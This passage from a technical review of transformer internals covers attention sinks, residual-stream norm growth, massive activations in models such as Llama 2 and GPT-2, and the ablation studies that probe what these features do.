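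Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, doubt that variance is the main signal after training. They note that averaging also makes the outputs at nearby positions similar, because those outputs share most of their terms. For unrelated vectors of equal length, the average of the first 10 has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the average of the first 11, but only 0.5 with the average of the first 40. In six-layer models with 10.6 million parameters, trained on tasks such as addition and reversing digits, these similarities gave the correct order of positions in the last layer in 76 to 85 percent of comparisons. Variance gave the correct order in 43 to 85 percent, where chance is 50 percent. Zuo and colleagues add that neither signal fully accounts for the models' accuracy, so the models probably also store position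 in some other way.

In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) find traces of absolute position in the attention of Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, even though these models use RoPE. They attribute the traces to the softmax denominator, which has more terms at later positions, and to signals that start at the first token.

### A toy task that produces attention sinks

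The softmax denominator is also central to the most detailed toy model of attention sinks. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, built it around an artificial task called Bigram-Backcopy. Each sequence is a start token followed by characters from a vocabulary of 64. The next character usually depends only on the current one, with probabilities taken from Shakespeare's text. After any of three trigger characters ("t", "e" and the space), however, the next character is a copy of the one before the trigger, so "a" and then "t" leads to another "a".

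A transformer with one attention head and one MLP learns to use the head for copying and the MLP for ordinary predictions. When Guo and colleagues zeroed the MLP, ordinary predictions fell to nearly random while copying remained better than chance. When they zeroed the head, copying failed but ordinary predictions were no worse. The head is therefore useful only at triggers. Elsewhere the MLP already gives the right probabilities, so any contribution from the head can only make them worse. Because softmax forces the head to attend to something, the trained head puts most of its weight there on the start token, which has the smallest value vector in the sequence. Guo and colleagues call such a head active at triggers and dormant elsewhere.

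Their analysis of how training gets there uses a simplified version of the model. Let $\alpha$ be the score between an ordinary character's query and the start token, $\beta$ the start token's value vector, and $v_1,\dots,v_M$ the value vectors of the other $M$ tokens, all of which have a score of zero. The head then outputs

$$\frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha}+M}\,\beta+\frac{1}{e^{\alpha}+M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}v_j.$$

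A large $\alpha$ shrinks the second term, which is what the ordinary tokens contribute.

Training pushes $\alpha$ up and $\beta$ down, and each change reinforces the other. While $\beta$ is small, moving weight to the start token reduces the unwanted second term, so $\alpha$ rises. Once $\alpha$ is large, $\beta$ makes up most of the output, so training shrinks whatever part of it disturbs the predictions, which makes the start token an even better place for surplus attention. Guo and colleagues prove that if $\beta$ stays small and constant, $\alpha$ grows like $\tfrac12\log t$, where $t$ is training time. Each further unit of $\alpha$ then takes about seven times as long as the one before, though the growth never stops. In the one-layer transformer, the loss was close to its minimum after 1,000 steps, but the sink kept strengthening until about step 100,000. A strong sink in a finished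 model may therefore be due in large part to long training, and its strength is a poor measure of how much the model's performance depends on it.

In this simplified model, the sink isn't necessary. Any value of $\alpha$ can give the lowest possible loss, because $\beta$ can be set to cancel the sum of the other value vectors. This works only because the analysis fixes how often each character has occurred. In varied text the sum changes, so a single fixed vector can't cancel it.

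*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that a sink is unavoidable in a related task where the tokens' contents are random. The model must output the average of the preceding token vectors at a trigger and zero at every other position. If it gave substantial weight to an ordinary token at an ordinary position, its value matrix would have to map that token's vector to almost nothing to output zero, and the token's content would then be missing from the average at the trigger. A one-layer softmax model with a small enough error must therefore put nearly all its attention on the start token at every ordinary position. For deeper models, the theorem guarantees a sink only in at least one layer, and a trained model with four layers of four heads contained a head without one.

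Both papers replaced softmax attention with ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't force the weights to sum to one. The toy models still learned their tasks, and the sinks disappeared. This is strong evidence that the sum-to-one rule causes the sink in these tasks. It doesn't show what else sinks do in language models, where other accounts propose functions such as limiting how much information mixes between tokens.

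### Which predictions held in real models

To compare the toy model with a real one, Guo and colleagues examined saved checkpoints from the training of OLMo-7B, an open language model.

| Prediction about the sink token | Toy transformers | OLMo-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its score advantage over other tokens grows logarithmically | Held | Inconclusive |
| Its value vector shrinks | Held | Held |
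| Nearly all other tokens give it the same score | Held | Held |
| Its residual-stream vector lengthens linearly during training | Held | Held |

The last prediction comes from experiments with three-layer toy models and is unproven. The third prediction is probably the most informative, because it came from the theory before anyone had reported it in language models. To test it, the researchers appended 128 random tokens, one at a time, to the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." The tokens' scores for the sink varied far less than their scores for other words. If this holds generally, the threshold that a sink sets for its head is almost constant.

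The OLMo evidence is narrow, since the main measurements come from one layer and this one short text. The sink's share of attention rose and its value vector shrank during overlapping periods of training, as mutual reinforcement predicts, but a third factor could have caused both changes.

Head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B is more direct evidence that a real model switches heads on and off. The head attends to the first token on Wikipedia text and spreads its attention over the context on code from GitHub. Zeroing its output considerably worsened the model's predictions on code but hardly changed them on Wikipedia. Guo and colleagues chose this head because its condition is easy to recognize, and they report that many others also switch with context, often for less obvious reasons. A circuit traced on a Wikipedia passage would correctly omit head 25, but it wouldn't show that attention to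 the first token keeps the head inactive, or that the head would start to matter if the text turned to code.

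## How norms grow and massive activations form in trained models

In GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters, the residual-stream vector of an ordinary token gets about 4.5 percent longer with each layer, at a fairly steady rate from layer 5 to layer 41. At that rate, the vector would grow roughly eightfold over 48 layers. The first token's vector instead becomes very long within a few layers, and averages of this kind usually leave it out.

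### Growth of the residual stream

The residual stream would grow somewhat even if later blocks' outputs were no larger than those of earlier blocks. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) shows that the sum of $L$ independent vectors of length 1 has a typical length of $\sqrt L$. But this growth slows with depth, so a steady 4.5 percent per layer requires outputs that keep getting longer. A layer's output that is perpendicular to the stream has to be about 30 percent as long as the stream to lengthen the stream by 4.5 percent.

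Normalization gives every block an input of about the same size, so the growth must come from the weights or from the direction of the inputs. In GPT-2 XL, the weights that produce the attention heads' outputs grow with depth at about the same rate as the outputs. The MLPs between layers 30 and 43 also produce outputs that grow exponentially with depth when they receive random vectors of a fixed size. This suggests the weights cause much of the growth, although the random vectors produced much larger outputs than real text does.

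One proposed reason for norm growth is that overshadowing an old feature is easier than cancelling it. To cancel a vector, a block has to write its exact negative, which depends on the vector's length in the stream, but the block's normalized input doesn't contain that length. The block can instead write each new feature a few percent longer than the last, and normalization then shrinks the old ones.

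This is still a guess, and models do seem to cancel some features. In some EleutherAI models, the stream's norm shrinks over part of the model's depth. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* that many layers in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B write vectors that point partly against the stream. They interpret this as erasing features.

Growth reduces the influence of early layers if later outputs keep pace with it. A vector written near the start of GPT-2 XL keeps its length, but once the stream is eight times as long, the vector's share of it is an eighth of what it was. In one test, each layer of GPT-2 XL could read only the outputs of the most recent layers. The loss was nearly 9 with the shortest window, compared with 3.14 normally, and it fell fastest as the window widened from 10 to 25 layers. Old outputs therefore lose influence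 gradually. The test probably understates their importance, because a window of 25 layers removes none of the outputs that the first 25 layers read.

In Llama 3.1 70B, the growth seems to weaken the late layers instead. Csordás and colleagues ran ten math problems through the model and found that block outputs grow more slowly than the stream. Each layer's contribution relative to the stream drops sharply around the middle and recovers only in the last few layers. Skipping a layer in the second half has little effect on predictions for later tokens, though it does affect the current prediction. They note that weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero during training, discourages the larger weights that late layers would need to keep up with the stream. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) also argues that a large stream norm limits late layers, and reports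 norms up to 120 times those of a design that controls for norm. The growth rate alone therefore doesn't show which layers matter most.

### Size and location of massive activations

A few enormous values make the first token's vector so long. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave the first systematic account of these values in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They call an activation massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the hidden state (the residual-stream vectors of all tokens at one layer). The table gives their measurements for three models.

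| Model | Two largest magnitudes | Median | Channels | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 2,622 and 1,547 | 0.2 | 1415, 2533 | First token; first period or newline |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,264 and 781 | 0.4 | 2100, 4743 | First token |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7,100 and 5,296 | 0.3 | 2070, 3398 | First token, delimiters, and words such as "and" and "of" |

The largest activations in Llama 2 70B exceed 15,000. In Llama 2 7B, a short sentence produces about 40,000 activations per layer, and at most four of them are massive.

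The values of massive activations hardly depend on the text. Over 100 long sequences, the largest activation in Llama 2 7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, or about 6 percent. In the 13B model the variation was about 1 percent. Mingjie Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations work like bias terms, the constants that a layer adds whatever its input. They support this by showing that replacing the activations with their averages leaves performance almost unchanged, while setting them to zero destroys it.

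Massive activations differ from outlier features, which are channels that are large at many tokens. The two Llama 2 models have 10 and 25 outlier features, and none of these is a massive-activation channel. The cutoff of 100 for massive activations is somewhat arbitrary. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) uses relative size instead, because smaller models show the same pattern at lower values.

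### How the values appear and disappear

In Llama 2 7B, massive activations appear in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, by Shangwen Sun and colleagues, traces this pattern to individual blocks. The paper gives each attention and MLP block its own number, so the MLP of layer 2 is block 4. This block writes the huge values into the residual stream. Later blocks write 100 to 1,000 times less to the same channels, so the values remain until block 62, the MLP of layer 31, writes similar values with the opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, block 14 of 72 injects the values and blocks 70 and 72 cancel them.

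A massive activation has almost the same value on every input, so training can probably store the right amount to subtract in the weights of a late block. That would explain how a late block can cancel it even though blocks can't easily erase old features. Massive activations can also return after being cancelled. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that they reappear at the first token in the last two layers, but have no explanation for it.

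### The MLP as a quadratic amplifier

A single MLP can produce such large values because, in Llama's design, it multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. Let $h$ be the normalized input, and let neuron $i$ have the two weight vectors $g_i$ (the gate) and $u_i$. The output in channel $k$ is

$$y_k=\sum_i D_{ki}\,\mathrm{SiLU}(g_i\cdot h)\,(u_i\cdot h),$$

where the matrix $D$, the down-projection, maps the neurons back to the residual stream. The function $\mathrm{SiLU}(x)=x/(1+e^{-x})$ is close to $x$ when $x$ is large and positive, and close to 0 when $x$ is large and negative.

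For tokens with massive activations in Llama 2 7B, Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that SiLU changes the gate values little. Replacing $\mathrm{SiLU}(x)$ with $x$ gives

$$y_k\approx\sum_i D_{ki}(g_i\cdot h)(u_i\cdot h)=h^\top U_k h,\qquad U_k=\sum_i D_{ki}\,g_i u_i^\top.$$

Each output channel is now a quadratic function of the input. Since $h^\top U_k h$ equals $h^\top U_k^\top h$, we can replace $U_k$ with the symmetric matrix $S_k=\tfrac12(U_k+U_k^\top)$. The output is then a sum of squared projections of $h$ onto the eigenvectors of $S_k$, each multiplied by its eigenvalue. In the massive-activation channels, one eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is far larger than the rest. If $s$ is its eigenvector, with length 1, then

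$$y_k\approx\lambda_k\,(s\cdot h)^2=\lambda_k\,d\cos^2\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $s$ and $h$. The last step uses the fact that RMSNorm gives $h$ a length of $\sqrt d$ once the gain is folded into the weights.

Suppose $d=4{,}096$ and $\lambda_k=1$. A vector in a random direction has a squared cosine of about 1/4,096 with $s$, so the output is about 1. For a vector whose cosine with $s$ is 0.5, the output is 1,024. Both vectors have the same length, so the difference comes from their direction.

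The massive-activation channels of Llama 2 7B share nearly the same direction $s$, so they become large together, and the ratio between their values, which depends only on their eigenvalues, hardly changes. The mechanism is visible in the weights. The down-projection has unusually large entries for a few neurons whose two weight vectors are nearly parallel, so each of these neurons roughly squares a single number.

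The first token reaches this direction almost regardless of what it is. It can attend only to itself, so each early attention block applies the same linear map to it in every prompt. Shangwen Sun and colleagues tried every vocabulary item in the first position of seven models, and in each model over 98 percent developed massive activations. The exceptions are mostly rare characters whose embeddings barely changed during training. Periods and newlines attend strongly to themselves in some early heads, so the output of those heads for these tokens also comes mostly from the tokens themselves.

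A later token's massive activation can also depend on one that already exists. *Mind the Spike* (2026) studied models that process both images and text, in which some image tokens develop massive activations after a text token does. Blocking an image token's attention to that text token suppressed the image token's massive activation on 75 to 100 percent of images. An explanation based only on the MLP would therefore miss part of the cause in these models. The quadratic MLP also isn't essential, since models trained with linear MLPs still develop smaller massive activations over several layers.

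### How normalization makes these tokens nearly constant

Consider a residual-stream vector with 4,096 channels, one at 1,000 and the rest at 1 or −1. Its root mean square is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1{,}000^2+4{,}095}{4{,}096}}\approx 15.7.$$

RMSNorm, with the gain set to 1, turns the 1,000 into 63.9 and shrinks the others to about 0.06. Without the large channel, the other values would have stayed at 1. No normalized value can exceed $\sqrt{4{,}096}=64$, so raising the 1,000 to 10,000 would hardly change the large channel's output.

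A second token could have the same large value but unrelated signs in the other channels. The cosine similarity between the two vectors would then be 0.996, compared with about 0 if the large channel is left out. When there are several large channels, the fixed ratio between them also makes the vectors nearly parallel. Shangwen Sun and colleagues observed this in Llama 2 7B, where tokens with massive activations point in different directions before the injecting block and in almost the same direction after it.

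This gives attention heads a stable target for surplus attention. Each head computes its keys from normalized vectors, so a nearly constant vector produces nearly the same key in every prompt. If training aligns the head's usual queries with that key, the token becomes an attention sink. Consistent with this explanation, Mingjie Sun and colleagues found that attention in Llama 2 7B concentrates on these tokens from layer 3, just after the massive activations appear.

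The token's other information remains in the stream, but the blocks can hardly read it. In the example, the 4,095 ordinary channels contribute only 0.4 percent of the vector's squared length. Until a late block cancels the 1,000, a component that writes an ordinary-sized vector to this token has only about a sixteenth of its usual effect on what later blocks read. The token mainly contributes a set of constants, which Shangwen Sun and colleagues describe as implicit parameters of the model. After the cancellation, normalization restores the ordinary channels to about 1, or to about 0.8 even if the cancellation is inexact and leaves 50 in the large channel.

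### Accounts based on a single layer or channel

Shi and colleagues attribute massive activations to one layer, which they name the Massive Emergence Layer (layer 7 in Qwen3-4B). In their account, the normalization before the MLP also contributes, because its gain is larger in some channels than in others. The first token's vector is concentrated in the high-gain channels, so its normalized vector is longer than those of other tokens. The MLP then amplifies it. This is compatible with the quadratic account, which folds the gain into the MLP's weights.

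Their removal tests fit a single origin less well. Removing the normalization step shrank the massive activation but did not eliminate it. When the MLP was removed, the activation still appeared in the middle layers and then faded, so some other block must have produced it. Layer 7 may therefore be the main source but not the only one.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, look for the origin of massive activations in a single channel of the MLP's normalized input. In Llama 3.2 1B, this is channel 894. In one example, it had a value of 8.8 at the first token, where every other channel was below 2 in magnitude. When they gave the MLP random inputs and moved the largest value into channel 894, the output contained massive activations. Moving it into channel 0 or channel 1742 did not produce them.

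Their explanation also leads to a quadratic. Let $x$ be the value in the gating channel $c$, and let $g_{jc}$ and $u_{jc}$ be the weights from that channel to neuron $j$. As $x$ grows, the neuron's gate approaches $g_{jc}x$ and its other factor approaches $u_{jc}x$. SiLU passes the gate on if $g_{jc}$ is positive and shuts it off if $g_{jc}$ is negative, so the whole output approaches

$$y\approx x^2\sum_{j:\,g_{jc}>0} g_{jc}\,u_{jc}\,D_j,$$

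where $D_j$ is column $j$ of the down-projection. In Llama 3.2 1B, one neuron dominates this sum, and its column has large entries in only a few channels. The output therefore has the same few large channels.

Mao and colleagues disagree with the earlier derivation about SiLU. They compared gate values before and after SiLU in six models and found a close match only in Llama 2 7B, where the cosine similarity was 0.97. In Qwen2.5 1.5B it was 0.23. However, they tested all neurons, and the quadratic requires SiLU to have little effect only on the few neurons that dominate the output.

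The two accounts differ more clearly on the sign of the input. The formula $\lambda_k(s\cdot h)^2$ gives the same output for $h$ and $-h$, whereas the gating account requires the channel to have a particular sign. When Mao and colleagues set channel 894 to 25 at the first token of Llama 3.2 1B, the massive activations remained, but when they set it to −25, the activations disappeared. If $s$ lies mostly along this channel, a pure square would have kept them in both cases, so SiLU's cutoff appears to matter in this model.

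The same experiment also casts doubt on the claim that one channel controls everything. The first token received about 89 percent of the next layer's attention at every setting of the channel from −2.5 upward, including 0. Ordinary tokens have values near 0 in this channel, so setting it to 0 should have removed the sink if the channel acted alone. The channel is enough to cause massive activations on random inputs, but other channels probably contribute on real text. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that explaining some models may require several channels.

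The papers mostly agree about the layer. The table counts layers from 1 and converts block numbers where necessary.

| Model | Shangwen Sun and colleagues | Shi and colleagues | Mao and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | not tested | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4 and 5 | 4 | not tested |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | not tested | 6 | 2 (in a version fine-tuned by DeepSeek) |

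Fine-tuning probably doesn't explain the gap in the last row, because Shi and colleagues found a difference of only one layer between the base model and Meta's instruction-tuned version. The gap may come from the different criteria used. Mao and colleagues look for an MLP with an output value above 100, while Shi and colleagues look for a jump of several hundredfold from the previous layer.

*Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) describes a "super weight" in Llama 2 7B, in an early down-projection, that connects neuron 7890 to channel 2533. Other evidence points to the same weight, since channel 2533 is one of the two with massive activations and neuron 7890 is one of two that Mao and colleagues identified from the gating channel. But in the paper's experiments compressing such down-projection matrices, recovering the super weight wasn't enough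 to recover the large activations, so they also depend on other weights.

The tendency of massive activations to originate in a single layer may also be specific to standard transformers. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) examined models that use softmax attention in only some layers and linear attention, which takes less compute, in the rest. When the softmax layers are far apart, a separate spike appears just before each one. When they are closer together, the spikes merge into the long plateau seen in standard transformers. This suggests that the plateau persists because nearly every layer of a standard transformer uses the large values for softmax attention.

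### Why training produces such large values

Stable keys alone don't explain values in the thousands. In the 4,096-channel example, a value of 300 would already give two unrelated tokens a cosine similarity of about 0.96. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, propose a second reason, which concerns the gradients that adjust the weights during training. If $g_t$ is the gradient at a head's output for token $t$, and $a_{ts}$ is the attention from $t$ to $s$, the gradient at the value vector of $s$ is

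$$\sum_{t\ge s}a_{ts}\,g_t.$$

An attention sink therefore collects gradients from many later tokens. In models including Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens.

A long residual-stream vector reduces this pressure. The gradient passing back through RMSNorm shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\mathrm{RMS}(x)$, so raising the root mean square from 1 to 15.7 cuts the gradient about sixteenfold. As this account predicts, when Chen and colleagues trained models with weaker gradients through the value vectors, the massive activations were much smaller but the attention sinks remained.

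McClendon and colleagues found that this damping depends on the length of the whole vector. When they zeroed large channels one at a time in a 51-million-parameter model, the gradient changed about as much as expected from the change in length, including for the largest channel.

Which channels become largest seems to vary by chance between training runs. Three versions of Pythia-410M, trained with different random seeds, share none of their top three channels. In the default version, the eventual top three were already the largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000. They made up 55 percent of the first token's squared length at step 16,000 and 99 percent at the end. An analysis that refers to a channel by number therefore applies only to that training run, not to other runs with the same architecture and training data.

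Weight decay limits how large the values get. In the 51-million-parameter model, the peak was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the weight decay, so quadrupling the weight decay roughly halved the peak. McClendon and colleagues couldn't determine why some of the early large channels stay large while others shrink.

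## Ablation experiments on attention sinks and massive activations

The main evidence that massive activations work as constants comes from experiments that set them to zero or to their average values in a trained model. Experiments on attention sinks have been harder to interpret because a sink's effect also depends on how much each token attends to it.

### Zeroing massive activations and replacing them with averages

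Mingjie Sun and colleagues replaced the massive activations in two Llama 2 models with either zero or each one's average over 100 text sequences. They did this only in the layer where the massive activations first appear (layer 2 in the 7B model and layer 4 in the 13B model) and let the later layers run as usual. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text (the exponential of the prediction loss; lower is better) and mean accuracy on five question-answering tests.

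| Massive activations | 7B perplexity | 7B accuracy | 13B perplexity | 13B accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their averages | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

In the 13B model, zeroing raises the loss from 1.6 to 8.7. After zeroing, both models do no better on the five tests than random guessing, which would score about 40 percent. The infinite perplexity probably comes from numerical overflow, since *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on the 7B model and found a perplexity of 8,977.

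A massive activation behaves like a bias term. Replacing it with its average, which is the same for every text, removes any information it carried about a particular text, such as the topic, but hardly changes performance. Setting it to zero also removes the constant part of its value, which the model needs, so performance falls.

The experiment still lets the input determine which tokens have massive activations. In Llama 2 7B these include the first period or newline, whose position varies from text to text. The control is also weak. Mingjie Sun and colleagues zeroed the same number of median-sized activations and saw no harm, but the median is about 0.2, so this shows that a tiny edit is safe but not what an edit of 2,000 would do in another channel.

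### Why the damage differs between models

Owen and colleagues repeated the experiment on many more models. Replacing massive activations with averages did little or no harm, but the effect of zeroing varied enormously. These are some of their perplexities on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to averages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
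| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 | 30.42 |
| OPT 6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

A model that gave each of Mistral's roughly 33,000 vocabulary items the same probability would have a perplexity of about 33,000. The zeroed Mistral's perplexity is about 800 times higher, so it must be making confident wrong predictions. This suggests that zeroing pushes the model into a state it never reached in training. Normally, a massive activation causes normalization to shrink the other channels of its token's vector to nearly zero. Without it, those channels return to full size, and every later head receives an unfamiliar key and value from a token that usually gets much of the attention. The increase in perplexity is therefore poor evidence of how much the massive activation contributes in normal use.

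An ablation that does little harm can also be misleading. Owen and colleagues found no clear rule for when zeroing massive activations damages a model, only a weak tendency for the damage to be worse where the activations rise quickly, stay constant and fall quickly. Zeroing did little harm in Phi-2 and OPT, where the activations build up over many layers, and in Falcon 2 11B, where they rise in several steps. A single edit removes only what earlier layers have written, so later layers in these models may have supplied the rest.

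### Three accounts of what a sink does

One formula covers the main accounts. Let $s_0$ be a head's score for the sink, $v_0$ the sink's value vector, and $s_j$ the scores for the other tokens. The head's output, before its output matrix, is

$$(1-g)\,v_0+g\,u,\qquad g=\frac{\sum_{j\ge1}e^{s_j}}{e^{s_0}+\sum_{j\ge1}e^{s_j}},$$

where $u$ is what the head would produce if the sink were absent. The number $g$ acts as a gate on the ordinary tokens.

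In the adaptive no-op account, $v_0$ is close to zero and a head closes its gate whenever its output would not be useful. The toy model of active and dormant heads works this way.

Another account is that sinks limit mixing between tokens. Attention copies information between tokens in every layer, and after many layers the tokens' vectors could become too similar. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, credit Barbero and colleagues with showing in 2025 that sinks prevent this over-mixing. According to *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism*, sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations limit mixing between the sink and the ordinary tokens. In one of the paper's interventions, removing the sink's value vector restored attention sinks even with massive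 activations fully suppressed. This makes sense if massive activations keep the sink token's content out of other tokens, because a sink without a value vector has no content to pass on.

The third account is that the sink acts as a stored bias. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) argue that it is mainly a key bias, a fixed key that absorbs surplus attention and adds little through its value. In Llama 3 8B, the first token's keys and values have much smaller norms than those of other tokens. The first token still gets high attention scores because its key points in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries.

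Mingjie Sun and colleagues also describe a bias, but theirs includes the value vector. They split the attention output of Llama 2 7B into the part from sink tokens and the part from all other tokens. On the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", the sink part was nearly identical at every token, and it looked much the same on other texts. In the formula, this part is a constant $v_0$ multiplied by $1-g$, which varies little. The two papers can both be right if $v_0$ is small but not zero.

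These accounts are compatible, since a no-op is an almost closed gate and a brake is many partly closed gates across the whole network. They differ in why the behavior is useful. If sinks are no-ops, the gate should close when a particular head has nothing to add, whereas if they are a brake, many heads should keep it partly closed even when they have found something relevant.

Fahradyan and colleagues propose that massive activations also make models robust to small adversarial changes in the input. When they zeroed the six largest activations in Pythia-160M, accuracy fell from 41 to 21 percent, and the share of predictions that survived an attack on the token embeddings fell from 6.6 to 1.0 percent. Zeroing six random activations changed both figures only slightly. But a badly damaged model may be easier to disturb for many reasons, so the drop is weak evidence that massive activations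 have a specific role in robustness. Their proof also assumes that layers take the unnormalized vector as input, so that a larger activation always moves the input further from the points at which neurons switch on or off. In a pre-norm transformer, normalization limits this effect.

### When a no-op requires a near-zero value

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, June 2026) contrasts the adaptive no-op with another hypothesis, broadcast. A broadcast sink has a value vector of ordinary size and adds a shared vector to many tokens. The attention pattern looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires examining the value vector.

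Their lemma makes this precise. Suppose a token gives the sink at least $1-\epsilon$ of its attention, the head's output has a length of at most $\delta$, and no value vector is longer than $V$. Then

$$\|v_0\|\le\frac{\delta+\epsilon V}{1-\epsilon}.$$

The sink's contribution equals the output minus the other tokens' contributions, so its length is at most $\delta+\epsilon V$. Dividing by the sink's attention weight proves the bound.

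With $V=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and 95 percent of the attention on the sink, $v_0$ has length at most 0.11. With 50 percent on the sink, the bound is 1.1, which rules out nothing, because the other tokens' values could cancel the sink's. The lemma therefore applies only to heads that concentrate almost all their attention on one token.

Fesser and colleagues then trained a single head to output zero for tokens on one side of a fixed boundary and reproduce all the others. This requires switching on and off, so a permanently inactive head would fail. In every run, the trained head learned a sink with a near-zero value vector. They also trained a two-layer model to add a transformed copy of one selected token to every position. This model learned a sink whose value vector was as long as those of other tokens.

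The pretrained models in their study are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. In DINOv2-G, the sinks formed two groups. One had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. The other had values of ordinary length and added nearly the same vector to every token. The researchers changed the sinks and measured the effect on the final patch vectors:

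| Change | Effect for no-op sinks | Effect for broadcast sinks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set the sink's value to zero | Small | Large |
| Use the head's average sink value | Small | Moderate |
| Use the sink's value from another image | Small | Moderate |
| Use an ordinary token's value | Large | Large |
| Remove attention to the sink | Large | Large |

The left column matches the no-op account, which predicts that the head needs somewhere to send its attention but can do without the sink's value. In the right column, as in the experiment on Llama 2, the average does much less harm than an unsuitable value. Fesser and colleagues conclude that the shared vector is largely the same for every image. The broadcast sinks they tested are thus closer to a stored bias than to a channel for information about the image.

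These results don't transfer directly to language models. A vision transformer's sink can attend to the whole image and could in principle summarize it, but the first token of a decoder attends only to itself, so it cannot hold any information about the text that follows.

### How much sink heads write

*SinkRouter* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) directly measured head outputs in language models whose first-token value vectors are close to zero in length, including Llama 3.1 8B. It compared heads that gave the first token more than 70 percent of their attention with heads that gave it less than 30 percent. For each head, it divided the length of the head's output vector by the length of the residual stream entering the block. In most layers, this ratio was much smaller for the heads that attended mostly to the first token. Their outputs were also less aligned with the attention block's total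 output. The first two layers behaved differently.

This is a correlation, but Liu and colleagues also used it to speed up text generation. Their method predicts which groups of heads will attend mostly to the first token and sets their output to zero. They calibrated it to skip about 60 percent of heads and report competitive accuracy on long-context tests. However, the method doesn't change how the model processes the prompt, which is when it reads most of a long document.

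Far fewer heads can be removed under a stricter test. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) zeroed heads in 14 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, choosing a new set of heads for each input. With the best selection rule for each model, an average of about 12 percent of heads could be zeroed while keeping accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, within 1 percent of the original. When heads were selected by their attention to the first token, less than 5 percent could be zeroed. In the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 7B, the figures were 1.5 percent for first-token attention and 19.5 percent for a rule based on the length of the head's output vector.

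A head can have an attention sink without being idle. Gu and colleagues count a head as having a sink if its average attention weight on the first token is above 0.3, and 99 percent of heads in Llama 3 8B meet that criterion. But Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could zero only 17 percent of heads in the closely related Llama 3.1 8B. Part of the gap between their result and that of Liu and colleagues probably arises because Liu's method selects heads again at each generated token, while Sandoval-Segura's removes a head for the whole input, including the few tokens where it may be needed.

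Researchers sometimes exclude attention-sink heads from an analysis even when ablating them has large effects. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) ranked heads in Pythia models by how much ablating each one changed the probability of the correct token. Many of the top heads behaved like attention sinks, especially early in training. The paper then excluded every head whose attention to the first token increased for all queries as the capability emerged. This is reasonable for a study of how heads learn to find particular tokens, but it leaves the large effects of the excluded heads unexplained.

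*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) tested single-head zeroing in GPT-2 small on a copying task. Five heads had larger effects than random heads and other heads in the same layer, and these effects replicated on new data. But the evidence that these heads were specific to copying was not robust.

### The sink circuit in GPT-2

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced how the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 directs attention to the first position. Besides its learned position vectors, the model has a query bias, a fixed vector $b$ that a head adds to every query. Leaving out scaling and terms that cancel in the softmax, the score that token $i$ gives token $j$ is

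$$q_i\cdot k_j+b\cdot k_j.$$

The second term doesn't depend on $i$. If it is large for the first position, every token is drawn there whatever its own content.

It becomes large in three steps. The embedding layer adds the first position's vector to the residual stream. The first layer's MLP turns that vector into massive activations in coordinates 138, 378 and 447. In later layers, the key weights map these coordinates to a key that points in much the same direction as the query bias. At the other positions, the keys produced by the position signal tend to point away from the query bias.

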